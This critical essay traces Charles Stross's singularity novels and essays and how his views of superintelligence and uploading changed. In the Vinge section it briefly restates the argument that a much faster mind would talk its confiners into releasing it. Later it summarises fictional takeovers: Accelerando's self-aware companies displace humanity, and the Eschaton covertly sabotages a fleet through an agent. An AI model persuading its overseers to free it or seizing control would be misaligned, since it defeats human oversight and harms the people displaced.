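# Charles Stross's singularity fiction and his changing view of the singularity

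## The singularity, uploading and what Stross believed at the start

Charles Stross (born 1964) is a British science fiction writer who lives in Edinburgh. Several of his novels concern the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people speed up technical change beyond what people can foresee or follow. Uploading, which means copying a brain's structure and activity into a computer so that the mind runs there, also features prominently in them. The main ones are *Singularity Sky* (2003), its sequel *Iron Sunrise* (2004), *Accelerando* (2005) and *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), which he wrote with Cory Doctorow. Stross later became a public sceptic about both ideas. The novels alone don't show whether he ever believed in them, since a novelist can write about something without expecting it to happen, but he also wrote essays and gave interviews while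 he was working on the early books.

Stross explained how he came to write fiction in his first answer in *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (Lebkowsky, 2003), a public interview that began in October 2003 on the WELL, an online community. He qualified as a pharmacist in 1987, lost sleep worrying that he might have poisoned somebody, and returned to university in 1989 for a conversion degree in computer science. He worked as a technical author and then as a web programmer. He joined the payments start-up Datacash as its first programmer, two weeks before the company formally existed, and left two months after its stock market flotation for a job that disappeared in the dot-com crash of 2000. By then he was writing the Linux column in the magazine *Computer Shopper*, and he supported himself through freelance journalism until the autumn of 2003, when he could live on his novels. His blog, *Charlie's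 Diary*, was already running when Stross (2003) gave its antipope.org address to the WELL's readers that November, and he was still posting to it in January 2026.

### Vinge's argument

The idea of the singularity that Stross took up comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

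Vinge started from the growth of computing power, which had risen steadily for decades. If that continued, machines would match the raw capacity of a brain within a generation or so. He considered several routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might become conscious, large networks might "wake up" along with their users, interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself.

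Vinge's account of what happens next depends on an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity can build a better machine than they could. That machine can build a better one again, and sooner. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. It ends with a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human. Vinge thought this would probably happen faster than any previous technical revolution, and he wondered what the world would look like a month or two afterwards, or a day or two. People now call such a rapid change a hard take-off, as opposed to a slow one that takes years or decades.

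Vinge distinguishes "weak" from "strong" superhumanity. A mind of human quality run on a faster computer would be only weakly superhuman. It would think what a person would think in less time, and that alone would not make the future unknowable. A strongly superhuman mind would be different in kind. Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of it would add up to one human insight. If strongly superhuman minds came to drive progress, people trying to forecast it would be in the dog's position, which is why Vinge claims that at the singularity "our models must be discarded".

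Vinge admitted that his argument had many uncertainties. A single neuron might do far more computing than most researchers supposed, in which case the hardware of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Engineers might also fail to automate the design of ever more complicated chips, and then hardware progress would level off and the runaway would never start. That last possibility deserves more weight than he gave it, because the explosion needs each improvement to make the next one easier, and Good's argument shows only that a better designer exists, not that the design problem stays within its reach. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. He thought that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible at all, since any government that held back would lose out to its rivals, and that a mind thinking a million times faster than the people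 confining it would find a way to talk them into releasing it. He preferred intelligence amplification, the use of computers and networks to make people cleverer, which he judged much easier than building a mind from nothing.

### Uploading and the matrioshka brain

The best-known picture of uploading is a thought experiment by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He retold it more briefly in *After Life* (1989). His motive was partly pride, as he did not want to live for aeons while superintelligent machines explained their discoveries to him in baby talk.

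The patient lies awake on an operating table, next to a computer that has the power of a human brain but no program to run. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres and detect the firing of the neurons there. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that models the layer, and adjusts it until its signals match those of the living tissue. The patient is then given a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes override the real tissue and feed the program's output to the rest of the brain. When the patient releases it, the tissue takes over again. The patient should feel no difference. Once satisfied, the patient lets the surgeon make the connection permanent, remove the idle cells and move down to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the computer is running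 a model of the whole brain. The surgeon lifts out the hand, the body dies, and the patient wakes in a new robot body without losing their train of thought.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found this horrific. Moravec meant it to reassure, by making the operation so gradual that nobody could name the layer at which the patient stopped being the patient. But the button tests only whether the remaining brain receives the signals it is used to. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on living tissue rather than the pattern of signals can reply that the patient would press the button, report no difference, and still fade away. Moravec assumes that the pattern is enough, and he accepts consequences stranger than the surgery. An uploaded person could run a thousand times faster, keep backups against accidents, travel between planets as a laser signal, or become two people by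 copying the program into a second machine.

Moravec also estimated how fast the computer would have to be. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each refreshed some ten times a second, and a vision program needs at least 100 instructions to compute one of them, which makes a billion instructions a second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec chose a factor between the two, 10,000, and got ten trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. With the price of computing falling a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in a little over two decades and a personal computer in four. The factor of 10,000 is plainly a guess, but Stross would still rely on the estimate.

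A matrioshka brain, named after nested Russian dolls, is a design for getting as much computing as possible out of a solar system. Stross explained the idea in a second WELL interview, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, introduced by Newcomb (2012), and credited most of it to Robert Bradbury, who worked it out in the mid to late 1990s. The builders turn most of the planets into a vast number of small free-flying computers, which orbit the sun at every angle and communicate by radio or laser. The innermost shell, near the orbit of Mercury, runs on sunlight. Computers give off the energy they use as heat, so each shell farther out can run on the waste heat of the one inside it, at a lower temperature. From outside, the swarm hides the star. The physicist Freeman Dyson had earlier imagined surrounding a star in this way to make room for living things, whereas Bradbury's design is for computing.

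### The Extropians

Bradbury's design grew out of earlier talk about "Jupiter brains" on the mailing list of the Extropians, a technological-optimist movement of the late 1980s and 1990s. Its members discussed AI, uploading, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and space colonisation. Stross told Newcomb's readers in 2012 that he had been on the list, or an early successor to it, from early 1991, and that he got many of the ideas in *Accelerando* there. He also said he first came across Ken MacLeod, another Scottish science fiction writer, on the list, as he had said in 2003.

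The Extropians had a reputation for wanting to be uploaded, but they probably had no party line on it. In the 2012 interview Jon Lebkowsky recalled an evening with Max More, a leading Extropian, who insisted that the movement aimed to improve and extend human beings, not to leave the body behind. The movement's magazine, *Extropy*, gives a different impression. Filiss, in *Uploading*, lists four articles from its 1992 to 1994 issues, three with "uploading" in the title and the fourth by Moravec. People close to the list were already making fun of the idea. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" to a character in MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). Stross later turned this joke about Christian prophecy into an argument.

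### What Stross said from 2000 to 2004

Stross came closest to endorsing the singularity in "After the Future Imploded", the introduction to his first story collection, *Toast* (Stross, 2002), which he wrote around 2000. He restates Vinge's argument with evident relish, calling the essay "frightening", and adopts Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. If Moravec is right, he writes, people have about thirty years left as the cleverest things around, and even if the estimate is a thousand times too low, they have only seven or eight more. That second figure is optimistic, because a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or twelve and a half years at the pace he gives for computer chips a few pages earlier, one doubling every fifteen months. He must have been counting on the pace to quicken, and he does say that it was quickening.

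Stross found the idea of a singularity in software "very hard to refute", and compared it to trying to disprove the possibility of heavier-than-air flight in the 1860s. The comparison favours the idea, since such flight proved possible. He thought that even if AI never worked, brain-to-computer interfaces promised something equally startling, and he expected changes in how human minds work to begin within ten to twenty years.

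Stross expresses reservations in the same essay. He points out that the whole case rests on treating intelligence as computation, which may prove to be a metaphor of its time, as clockwork was for the eighteenth century. (He attributes the opposing view to believers in an immaterial soul and names Roger Penrose and John Searle, which is unfair to both, since each holds that the physical brain produces the mind and denies only that computation is sufficient.) He also says of "Bear Trap", the one story in the book set beyond the singularity, that "half the time I don't believe a word of it myself". The story shows people living alongside vastly greater intelligences, which even someone who took Vinge seriously would have trouble believing, so the remark need not be a sign of early scepticism.

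Early in 2002 Stross wrote an essay for a planned singularity issue of *Whole Earth Review*, the magazine that had printed Vinge's paper. The magazine folded before publishing it, and he posted the essay online; Boing Boing's *Panopticon Singularity* (2004) linked to it that January. *The Panopticon Singularity* gives Vinge's definition but then describes a different kind of singularity, one in which processes outside human control determine how people behave. Stross's example is cannabis, which many people smoke even though it is illegal. After a panopticon singularity, they would be unable to smoke it. He goes through ten technologies, from cameras that recognise a person's walk to chips that enforce copyright, and expects most of them within ten years. A shortage of police had always limited human policing, but a network of machines can grow by adding more machines. Legislators had also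 never written laws expecting the police to catch everyone who broke them.

The danger here comes from cheap software that runs around the clock, deployed by ordinary officials under pressure to do something about terrorism. The software does not need to be superintelligent. Stross did not dismiss Vinge's singularity, but he was more worried about who would own the machines in the meantime. He thought that either kind of singularity might hasten or suppress the other.

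By his 2003 interview with Lebkowsky, Stross was more distant from the Extropians. When one participant said he had enjoyed what he took to be a parody of them in *Singularity Sky*, Stross answered that he would have to call himself a "fellow-traveller". He did not "buy the complete package" and found some of their proposed methods dubious, though he didn't say which. He had no objection to their goals and principles.

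Stross answered more fully when Doctorow asked whether he believed that the right tools in the right hands would end the world's inequities. He said they would not do so completely, because somebody would first have to define human happiness, and people want things that cannot be reconciled. On a planet of fifty billion people, a machine that can build anything is no help to someone whose idea of fulfilment is a hundred square kilometres of wilderness. He suspected that the dream was really one of self-sufficiency, but human beings are pack animals who crowd into cities and specialise because life is short.

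Stross granted that intelligence amplification could overturn all this. "But first we need to know what the hell intelligence *is*," he wrote, or at least how to make it more effective at things people are not already good at. Google made him a better researcher but would not help him use a lathe. Vinge's argument treats intelligence as one quantity that a designer can increase. If it is instead a collection of separate abilities, a machine might improve enormously at some of them without getting better at designing minds, which is the ability the runaway depends on. Stross did not take the objection that far in 2003, and only raised it as a question that needed an answer first.

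His view of the hardware had also changed. In the *Toast* introduction he wrote that chips were doubling in speed every fifteen months and that the pace was accelerating. In November 2003 he said on the WELL that Moore's Law, the rule of thumb behind those doublings, was close to its limit, and that the computer industry might be about to stall as aerospace had after 1968. He also no longer needed AI to explain why the near future was hard to write about. He said that someone who thought AI impossible would have the same trouble looking twenty years ahead, and gave mobile phones and American religious fundamentalism as examples of what earlier writers would have struggled to foresee.

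There is less early evidence of Stross's views on uploading. In *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?*, Worth's 2004 profile of Stross and Doctorow for *Popular Science*, Stross repeated an image from the *Toast* introduction: "We're staring into a fogbank". Worth also reported that both men tended to scoff at people who longed to live for ever as disembodied minds in a big computer. That is Worth's paraphrase, and the novel he cites in support is Doctorow's, so it is weak evidence of what Stross thought. It does fit the birthday list that Stross had given the WELL a few months before. He asked for a pocket robot, a spray can of "utility fog" (a cloud of tiny machines that can take any shape) and a brain implant holding the Library of Congress, none of which required uploading. He did not think these gifts would bring about the singularity, but he thought they might help him write.

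## Singularity Sky (2003) and Iron Sunrise (2004): a superintelligence that sets one rule

*Singularity Sky* came out in the summer of 2003, but Stross wrote it before most of the essays and interviews in which he discussed the singularity. He told Lebkowsky's readers that he finished it around the end of 1998, and that it took him about three years because he was also working as a programmer. He called it *Festival of Fools*, but another novel with a similar title was about to appear, so his editor suggested a new title with "singularity" in it because the word was fashionable. The title is therefore poor evidence of how seriously Stross took the idea.

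In the novel's back-story, a superintelligence emerges in the twenty-first century, so fast that nobody notices until nine-tenths of the people on Earth vanish in one day. It calls itself the Eschaton, a theological term for the end of the world. In a short message left on computer networks and monuments, it states that it is not God, that it is descended from humanity and exists in humanity's future, and that nobody may violate causality within its "historic light cone", meaning the part of space and time from which a signal no faster than light could have affected it. Otherwise it mostly leaves people alone.

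The missing people are alive on other planets. The Eschaton sent them there through wormholes, one year into the past for every light-year of distance. Penguin Random House, the publisher, describes colonies scattered over a thousand parsecs and three thousand years, which fits this ratio, since a thousand parsecs is about 3,260 light-years. Settlers who land a thousand light-years away, a thousand years early, could radio Earth at once, but the message would arrive just as they were disappearing. The colonies can therefore build up a long history without being able to warn anybody by radio. A ship that travels faster than light could deliver a warning in time, and by the time of the story, some centuries after the Eschaton's appearance, many worlds have such ships.

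### Why faster-than-light travel allows messages to the past

Suppose a ship leaves Earth at 60 per cent of the speed of light, and both have radios that work instantly. According to relativity, a clock moving at that speed runs at four-fifths of the normal rate. On day 100 Earth sends a message. By Earth's reckoning the ship's clock is slow, so the message arrives on the ship's day 80. The crew answer immediately. To them, though, Earth is moving and its clock is the slow one, so they reckon it is day 64 there. Their reply reaches Earth that day, 36 days before Earth sent the original message.

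Neither side is mistaken, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and relativity gives no reason to prefer one observer's view. With ordinary radio, the signal is too slow for this disagreement to let a reply arrive before the original message was sent. Earth's message of day 100 would reach the ship on Earth's day 250, and the answer would get home on day 400. A reply could arrive too early even without instant radio. Any faster-than-light signal would be enough if the ship were moving fast enough, including a letter carried by a faster-than-light courier.

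If someone on Earth reads the reply on day 64 and decides not to send the message on day 100, the crew has no message to answer. A novelist who wants faster-than-light ships must abandon relativity, allow people to rewrite the past, or explain why they don't, and Stross explains that a superintelligence stops them.

The Eschaton grew out of particular events in twenty-first-century computing, and anyone who could send a message back to that century could prevent them. Its rule therefore covers only its own history, not time travel in general. It enforces the rule by blowing up stars or causing impacts on the planets of those who experiment. The rule also protects the Eschaton's monopoly on a technique it depends on. In the novel, machines overtake people by sending information into their own past, which in principle lets a computer have an answer before it has done the work.

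In 2003 Stross gave two reasons for inventing the Eschaton. It was "a tap-dance around the yawning abyss of the Vingean singularity", and it reconciled faster-than-light travel with general relativity's requirement that nothing violate causality. The first reason addressed a practical problem for writers of space opera, science fiction about interstellar fleets and empires. If Vinge was right that nobody can foresee a world run by superhuman minds, a writer could not fill the far future with recognisable people. Stross lets the singularity happen but keeps the superhuman mind in the background and gives it one wish that a reader can understand. Vinge would probably have called this cheating, as Stross concedes with the word "tap-dance", because nothing in Vinge's argument suggests that such a mind would have only one use for us and otherwise leave us alone.

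Stross put the second reason loosely. General relativity contains no such requirement, and some solutions to its equations include loops in time. Relativity does establish that a means of signalling faster than light could also be used to send messages to the past. The Eschaton leaves the physics as it is and punishes anyone who uses it to violate causality.

When a participant asked how plausible his futures were, Stross answered "not very" for this book. He complained that it relied on a "very strongly anthropic force" to hold things together and that it insisted on faster-than-light travel. These complaints are about the space-opera setting, not the idea of machines becoming cleverer than people, so they are not evidence that he already doubted the singularity. He thought *Accelerando* was more rigorous because it starts much closer to the present. "Bear Trap", the story in *Toast* that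 he only half believed, is also set in the Eschaton universe.

Stross told the WELL that *Accelerando* had no connection with the Eschaton novels, but the two settings are easy to confuse. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018) has the Eschaton arriving in *Accelerando*, and a caption in Black Gate's *You Will Know—Singularity! Singularity Sky by Charles Stross* lists *Accelerando* as a sequel.

### The Festival and its gifts

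The story takes place in the New Republic, whose founders came mainly from eastern Europe and remembered the economic collapse that followed communism. The Eschaton had given each colony cornucopia machines, factories that assemble almost any object atom by atom, including copies of themselves. After a civil war, the winners destroyed the republic's last machine. They held most technology at the level of the late nineteenth century so that everyone would have a fixed place in society, which an aristocracy and a secret police enforce.

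In 2003 Stross described the book as a critique of conservatism, specifically the kind he associated with the philosopher Leo Strauss, in which a few enlightened people lead a majority who count for little. He admitted that he had not been conscious of all the parallels while writing. He also wanted to make fun of space opera, and modelled the Republic's navy on the Russian Baltic Fleet, which sailed halfway round the world in 1904 and 1905 before the Japanese destroyed it at Tsushima.

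The first draft had no Festival. Stross said in 2003 that the draft did not work and that he needed an antithesis to the Republic. In a 2013 "crib sheet", his name for a blog post about how he came to write one of his novels, he recalled that he had been reading too much David Weber, who writes about space navies on Napoleonic lines, and wondering why such navies always met their equals. After writing his fleet's voyage, he realised he had forgotten to give it an enemy. He mentioned this in an Edinburgh pub in August 1997, during the city's arts festival, and a friend suggested using the festival as the enemy. The later account is funnier and less political, but in both accounts Stross added the Festival late, to fix the plot.

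The Festival is a society of uploaded minds that travels between stars in tiny probes and builds whatever else it needs from local material. It exists to repair gaps in the flow of information across the galaxy. When it reaches Rochard's World, a backwater of the New Republic, it drops thousands of telephones from orbit. It offers anyone who picks one up anything they want in return for telling it something new. Burya Rubenstein, an exiled revolutionary, gives it a political tract on what a sudden singularity would do to a repressive state and asks for a cornucopia machine.

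Such a machine can copy itself, so one is enough. The government's power had rested on controlling the goods people needed, and according to the review in Strange Horizons, the old order collapses within days once every material want can be met. Farms float in glass spheres, towers climb into the stratosphere, and self-replicating robots roam the countryside attacking people. The governor, Duke Felix, wishes to be a boy again, with talking animals for friends and exciting adventures, and comes to regret it. Rubenstein does not get the revolution he wanted either. People who can have anything need neither his committees nor the Duke, and his own followers become as rigid as the regime they are fighting.

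Uploaded people survive in this novel, but they do not stay anything like us, which makes uploading very different from Moravec's reassuring operation. No individual member of the Festival ever appears. In a passage quoted in Kara.Reviews' *Singularity Sky*, a character insists that the Festival isn't remotely human, calls it "a self-replicating information network", and says that declaring war on it makes as much sense as declaring war on sleep. The copies aren't safe either. A solar flare once damaged the stored minds of the Mimes, who travel with the Festival, and they now turn the people they meet into zombies, possibly in a botched attempt to communicate.

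Stross said in 2003 that the gifts brought "transient wealth", along with headaches and atrocities, but did not fundamentally change the nature or attitudes of the people. Even the radicals, he said, wanted to hold a revolution the way their great-grandfathers had. Most people drifted back to what they knew, because the new machines were unreliable and could kill anyone who did not understand them. He compared this with the literacy campaigns of Leninist governments, which knew that people who cannot read cannot take in new ideas, whereas the Festival hands out the machines without the education.

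This is a sceptical idea for a singularity novel, since it means unlimited technology need not transform the people who get it. But Stross overstates it. Some inhabitants change their bodies and minds past recognition, and the Duke leaves with the Festival. The colonists who go back to their old habits are mostly those who wanted the gifts least. Even they split up at the end, when one group returns to imperial rule in Novy Petrograd while Rubenstein and others settle in Plotsk, where two visitors from Earth open a shop offering "access to tools and ideas".

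The visitors are Rachel Mansour, a United Nations agent, and Martin Springfield, an engineer, and they speak for the side Stross plainly prefers. Earth has no real government, and Rachel lectures a young secret policeman on how information wants to be free. She thinks people can live with some terrorism and crime more easily than with total surveillance. A contributor to Crooked Timber's *Why you should read Charles Stross* (2009) likes the speech but asks how a society gets from the surveillance before a singularity to such freedom after it. The novel has no answer, although Stross had raised the same worry in his panopticon essay.

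R. U. Sirius, a founder of the cyberculture magazine *Mondo 2000*, was the WELL participant who enjoyed "the parody of the extropians". He didn't say where he saw it, but the most likely place is Rubenstein's movement, which preaches Marxism-Gilderism, a mix of the ideas of Karl Marx and George Gilder, an American champion of free markets and computer networks. Its slogan uses the phrase "from each according to his imagination". The Extropians also combined libertarian politics with hopes of technological transcendence, and Rubenstein's lieutenant eagerly adopts every available implant early. Black Gate suspects a nod to Ken MacLeod's early novels instead, and both readings may be right. Stross did not dispute that it was a parody. He was a fellow-traveller, so it was presumably affectionate, but a committed believer would be less likely to show the revolution failing because its leaders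 had learned nothing.

Meanwhile, the navy sets out to rescue the colony by a route that loops through the future and back, so that it arrives sooner than an ordinary journey would allow. The Eschaton forbids this, and Rachel fears that it will destroy inhabited worlds in response. She does not know that Martin works for the Eschaton. He has put an error of sixteen microseconds into the drive software, just enough to make the fleet late and the manoeuvre look unworkable. The Festival's robots then eat the ships. Although the Eschaton can explode stars, it uses a hired contractor to stop the fleet's plan, which suits the story and takes the least effort.

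### *Iron Sunrise* and the end of the series

The sequel, *Iron Sunrise*, appeared in 2004, with a British edition to follow in February 2005. It begins when someone breaks the Eschaton's rule by using a causality-violating weapon to blow up the sun of an inhabited planet called Moscow. Kara.Reviews' *Iron Sunrise* stresses that the Eschaton does not stop the attack. Moscow's automatic defences retaliate with a slower-than-light attack on New Dresden, a neighbouring world that is innocent. Only Moscow's surviving leaders can call off the attack on New Dresden, and someone is trying to assassinate them. Rachel and Martin have to protect them and find out who destroyed the star.

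The Eschaton is therefore neither all-seeing nor all-powerful, and it has to act through people. Under the name Herman, which it also used with Martin, it has been advising and training Wednesday, a teenage refugee from a space station in the path of the blast. She comes to wonder, with good reason, whether Herman is acting in her interests. In the first book, ordinary people were fairly safe as long as nobody tampered with time, but in this one the Eschaton is recruiting young people for a struggle they know little about.

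The enemies in *Iron Sunrise* are the ReMastered, whom Stross described in 2003, before the book came out, as Nietzschean space Nazis. TV Tropes gives his working title as *Space Nazis Must Die*. According to elfs's 2007 review, *Iron Sunrise, By Charlie Stross*, the ReMastered serve an "unborn god" that may or may not exist somewhere in the future, and they store the minds of the people they upload so that this god can possess them. In Moravec's version of uploading, the patient controls the procedure with a button, whereas the ReMastered force it on the people they conquer, for the benefit of a rival superintelligence. The reviewer also describes the Eschaton as a brake that keeps people from a second singularity, and thinks the point of the sequel is to threaten that brake.

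Readers expected a third book because the struggle is unresolved, but Stross never wrote one. In a blog post of September 2010 he called the universe of the two novels "broken" because of mistakes he had made in *Iron Sunrise*. TV Tropes places these mistakes at the end of the novel. His later crib sheet gives a similar account, and *Charles Stross's Eschaton novels* (2013), a reader's brief notes on the pair, says that he had painted himself into a corner. One difficulty is that the setting holds together only while the Eschaton can enforce its rule. Once an enemy can break the rule and survive, either side might go back and undo earlier events, so it becomes hard to give any event lasting consequences. But if the Eschaton wins, there is no threat left to write about.

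Stross abandoned the series because of flaws in its construction, not because he had lost faith in the singularity. In the same post, he called *Singularity Sky* "quirky but not well-plotted". The third novel he had in mind, *Space Pirates of KPMG*, would have returned to the New Republic ten years later, as the economic damage from Rochard's World spread through all its planets. The Republic's unpaid sailors would have deserted and become violent pirates, then run into the established pirates, who board ships, audit the cargo and make their money by trading on what they learn.

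## Accelerando (2005): a family lives through the singularity

*Accelerando* follows three generations of one family through the singularity, which Stross had kept in the background of the Eschaton novels. In 2003, while still writing the book, he described it to Lebkowsky's readers as "the actual in-your-face novel about the singularity" and joked that it would be obsolete by the time he finished.

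Twenty years after *Accelerando* came out, Stross told the news agency AFP that he had been an overworked programmer at a dot-com start-up, close to a nervous breakdown from coping with exponential growth, and had wanted to "bottle up all the future shock". The start-up was probably Datacash, where he had burned out by early 2000. He got many of the book's ideas from the Extropians' mailing list, but its pace and panic came from his job. The breathless early chapters are therefore poor evidence that he longed for the singularity, since someone in that state could just as well have dreaded it.

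Stross (2005), in *Accelerando*, lists the book's nine stories, which all ran in *Asimov's Science Fiction*, from "Lobsters" in June 2001 to "Survivor" in December 2004. He says the book took him five years to write. In May 2026, posting as cstross on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, he misdated the magazine appearance of "Lobsters" to 2002. He has been more consistent about when he wrote it, which was in 1998 or early 1999. The views behind the book cannot be assigned to a single date, because he wrote "Lobsters" before the introduction to *Toast*, where he came closest to endorsing the singularity, and the last stories appeared after he had called himself only a fellow-traveller of the Extropians.

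*Accelerando* is a fix-up, a novel assembled from stories first published separately. Kirkus Reviews' *Accelerando* (2005) introduced it as one. Stross had told the WELL that his publisher was "institutionally allergic to fix-ups", so officially it was not one. He also compared the novel to a multi-book series that had been through a car crusher.

### From Amsterdam to a brown dwarf

Stross groups the stories into three parts. "Slow Takeoff" is about Manfred Macx, who thinks up business ideas, gives them away, and lives on what the people he makes rich give him in gratitude. The world is odd, but a reader can still follow it. Manfred's glasses do so much of his thinking that when a thief takes them in Edinburgh, he has to work out who he is and why he is there.

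"Point of Inflexion" follows his daughter Amber. As a teenager she escapes her mother, Pamela, by making herself the legal slave of a shell company and joining a ship to Jupiter, where she founds her own state. An uploaded copy of her travels to a brown dwarf, a dim failed star three light-years away, to investigate an alien communications router. Beyond it she finds a matrioshka brain whose builders have disappeared. Scavengers and runaway corporations have taken it over and try to use the visitors as money. Back home, machines have started taking the inner planets apart.

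In "Singularity" the surviving family, now including Amber's son Sirhan, lives in cities floating on Saturn. Amber stands for election on a plan to flee the solar system and loses, but the lobsters from the first story, who now have large ships, offer a way out. "Survivor" is set about three centuries later, around the brown dwarf.

### The clock

Most chapters contain a news bulletin on the state of the solar system. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a post on LessWrong (a forum largely about AI and reasoning), collects these bulletins, which together track the singularity's progress. Stross measures this progress by dividing the solar system's computing power, in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), by its mass.

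In 2003 Stross said he had stolen the timetable from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes books predicting the singularity, but he got the title of Kurzweil's book wrong. A hostile review of *Accelerando* on a reader's blog, The Stone City, gives the correct title, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and treats the novel's early chapters as a fictional version of Kurzweil's timetable. Stross later told AFP that Kurzweil had himself "strip-mined" the Extropians' list.

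In the second story, the babies born each day add about 10²³ MIPS of computing power, and so do the chips made each day. By the 2030s, nine billion people supply 10²⁸ MIPS and their machines 10³³. Averaged over the planets' combined mass of about 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, that is more than one MIPS per gram, the threshold Stross chose for the singularity. Growth also speeds up, with the number of processors doubling every fourteen months in the third story and every twenty million seconds, or under eight months, in the fourth. Stross had assumed the same acceleration in the *Toast* introduction.

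The absolute figures can't be a forecast. They give each human brain about 10¹⁸ MIPS, a hundred billion times Moravec's estimate, which Stross had adopted in *Toast*. They also require an ordinary chip of the 2010s to run at more than 10¹⁵ MIPS, which no chip has ever approached. But the ratios between the figures are consistent. Once a thousandth of the planets' mass has become processors, the total reaches 10⁴² MIPS, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ MIPS per gram of processor. That is slightly less than Stross's figures give for a gram of brain, so the machines are far ahead at this stage because there is so much more of them, not because each gram computes more. A gram of processor doesn't far outdo a brain until the eighth story, where it simulates all the possible experiences of a human life in a few minutes.

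A commenter on the LessWrong post draws a similar contrast with Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which people exploring an ancient archive accidentally revive a hostile program that makes itself superintelligent and kills them. That program needs only the right algorithm to become superintelligent, whereas in *Accelerando* computing becomes so abundant that society as a whole passes beyond human understanding. Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one, is closer to Vinge's novel. Stross's version also has a natural end, because the supply of planets is limited. In one bulletin, the solar system is on the steep part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at the top.

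Nobody in the book can say when the singularity took place. A bulletin in the eighth story is dated a gigasecond (about 32 years) after it, but reports that people are not even sure it happened. Their uncertainty is reasonable if the singularity is measured with a smooth curve, because people would notice nothing special on the day the curve passed a round number like one MIPS per gram.

### Lobsters, copies and debts

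In "Lobsters", a courier hands Manfred a disposable phone outside an Amsterdam brewery. The caller claims to be an AI belonging to the KGB, has taught itself English by feeding children's television to a neural network, and wants to defect. Manfred suggests it post its state vector, a complete description of its mind, on file-sharing networks so nobody can ever delete it. The caller is horrified because it would lose its autonomy, and Manfred throws the phone into a canal.

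Manfred and the caller disagree about what copies of a mind are for. Manfred sees them as backups, which Moravec listed among the benefits of uploading. The caller has presumably seen the drawback that anyone who holds a copy can run it, and perhaps alter it or put it to work. It also fears software licences, because an uploaded mind could lose the equivalent of an organ in a copyright dispute. Manfred, it points out, need not worry that a cereal company will repossess his small intestine for digesting unlicensed food.

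The callers turn out to be Californian spiny lobsters. Researchers in San Diego have been uploading them without their consent, one neuron at a time, beginning with the nerve cells that work the stomach. The copies are "looking to escape from humanity's interference" (Glenn, 2022, *HADRON AGE SF (42)*). Manfred finds them work, and in effect asylum, as the crew of an automated factory in space. This arrangement sets a legal precedent for later uploads. By making the first uploads laboratory animals, Stross raises the question of what uploads are owed before any human has a stake in the answer.

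Amber's starship is the size of a drinks can and weighs a kilogram. Lasers near Jupiter push its hundred-kilogram sail, and it carries the uploaded minds of some sixty people, including a copy of Amber. The original Amber stays behind, marries, has a son, Sirhan, and dies. When the travellers return and move into new bodies, Sirhan meets a mother who never gave birth to him, and bailiffs, themselves intelligent programs, arrive to repossess her. Moravec had mentioned such duplication only in passing, but Stross uses it to ask who the child's mother is and who can be made to pay.

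Stross also includes people who have no original in the usual sense. The superhuman minds of the inner solar system reconstruct historical figures from their writings and their descendants' genes, run them for reasons nobody understands, and dump them on Saturn. The new arrivals receive an information sheet explaining that their memories, including any memory of dying, are fabricated and that "this is the first time you have ever been alive". They must report at once if they suspect that they are fictional characters. They may take the dead person's name if the death is confirmed, but they have no claim on the property.

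With so much copying, the human population in the eighth story can be counted as either six billion or sixty billion, depending on whether one includes divided copies of posthumans and simulations of the dead. In the introduction to *Toast*, Stross had worried that treating intelligence as computation might be a metaphor of its time. In *Accelerando* he makes the metaphor literally true, and the book's comedy and much of its horror come from that.

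### Companies that run themselves

Superintelligence reaches the novel's world largely through company law. The law already treats a company as a person that can own things, sign contracts and sue, and Manfred uses this to build a web of companies that need no people. In a passage that a reader quotes in eamag's Hacker News thread on the book, a lawyer's call wakes him, and he takes revenge by listing the officers of one company. Its president, secretary and chair are all other companies in the web. They own all its shares in equal parts, and their regulations are written in the programming language Python.

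At this stage the companies only need to be fast, not intelligent. The American government has split Microsoft into firms that create subsidiaries, float them on the stock market and swap them so fast that by the time a tax demand arrives, the company that owes the money no longer exists. A firm that waits for a person to approve each decision will lose to one that doesn't, so owners have a reason to take people out of one decision after another. By the 2050s the companies have become self-aware, and they push humanity out of its dominant position. As in Stross's essay on the panopticon singularity, the trouble starts with cheap software used by ordinary people.

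The scenario is weakest in assuming that governments would let it happen. One commenter in the thread thought the world was on track for AI courts that settle lawsuits between AI companies in milliseconds, but other readers doubted that human judges would ever give up their power. Someone answered that arbitration clauses already keep many disputes out of court, which is true, but arbitration depends on courts to enforce the result. Stross does eventually show people restricting companies. By the time most of the inner planets are gone, it is a crime on Saturn to form a limited liability company, and the information sheet gives the singularity as the reason.

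Economics 2.0 replaces capitalism with a set of algorithms that distribute resources better than any market of human buyers and sellers could. Nobody can take part fully without surgery on the mind that removes much of what made it human. Saturn's people are richer than any earlier society, with free food, housing and monster trucks, but they live in a backwater. They cannot bid for anything the superhuman minds want, including the Earth.

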